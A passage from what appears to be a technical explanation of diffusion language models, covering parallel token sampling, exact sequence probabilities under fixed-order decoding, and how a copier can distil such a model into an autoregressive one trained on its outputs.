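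In practice, the bound may not describe the model's actual outputs. To save time, a service can reveal several tokens at once and draw each one independently. If a model gives "New York" and "Los Angeles" a probability of one half each and draws both words at the same time, it will write "New Angeles" a quarter of the time. Many samplers also start with the tokens that the network predicts with the most confidence, so the order is no longer random.

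One exception is a model that always reveals one token at a time in a fixed order. The chain rule then gives the exact probability of a sequence, as for any autoregressive model. This takes one network evaluation per token, because the network lacks the causal mask that would let it score all the tokens at once.

A copier who sees only text can train the same way when the target is a diffusion model. The copier can fine-tune an autoregressive model on the target's answers, or use GAD or SODA, and the copy will compute exact probabilities for token sequences even though the target can't. The difference matters only to a copier who wanted log-probabilities from the target. The owner of a diffusion model could return each token's probability when the model revealed it, but their product is the probability of the text for only one order of revealing the tokens. The copier would need the average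 over all orders to measure how far the copy is from the target.
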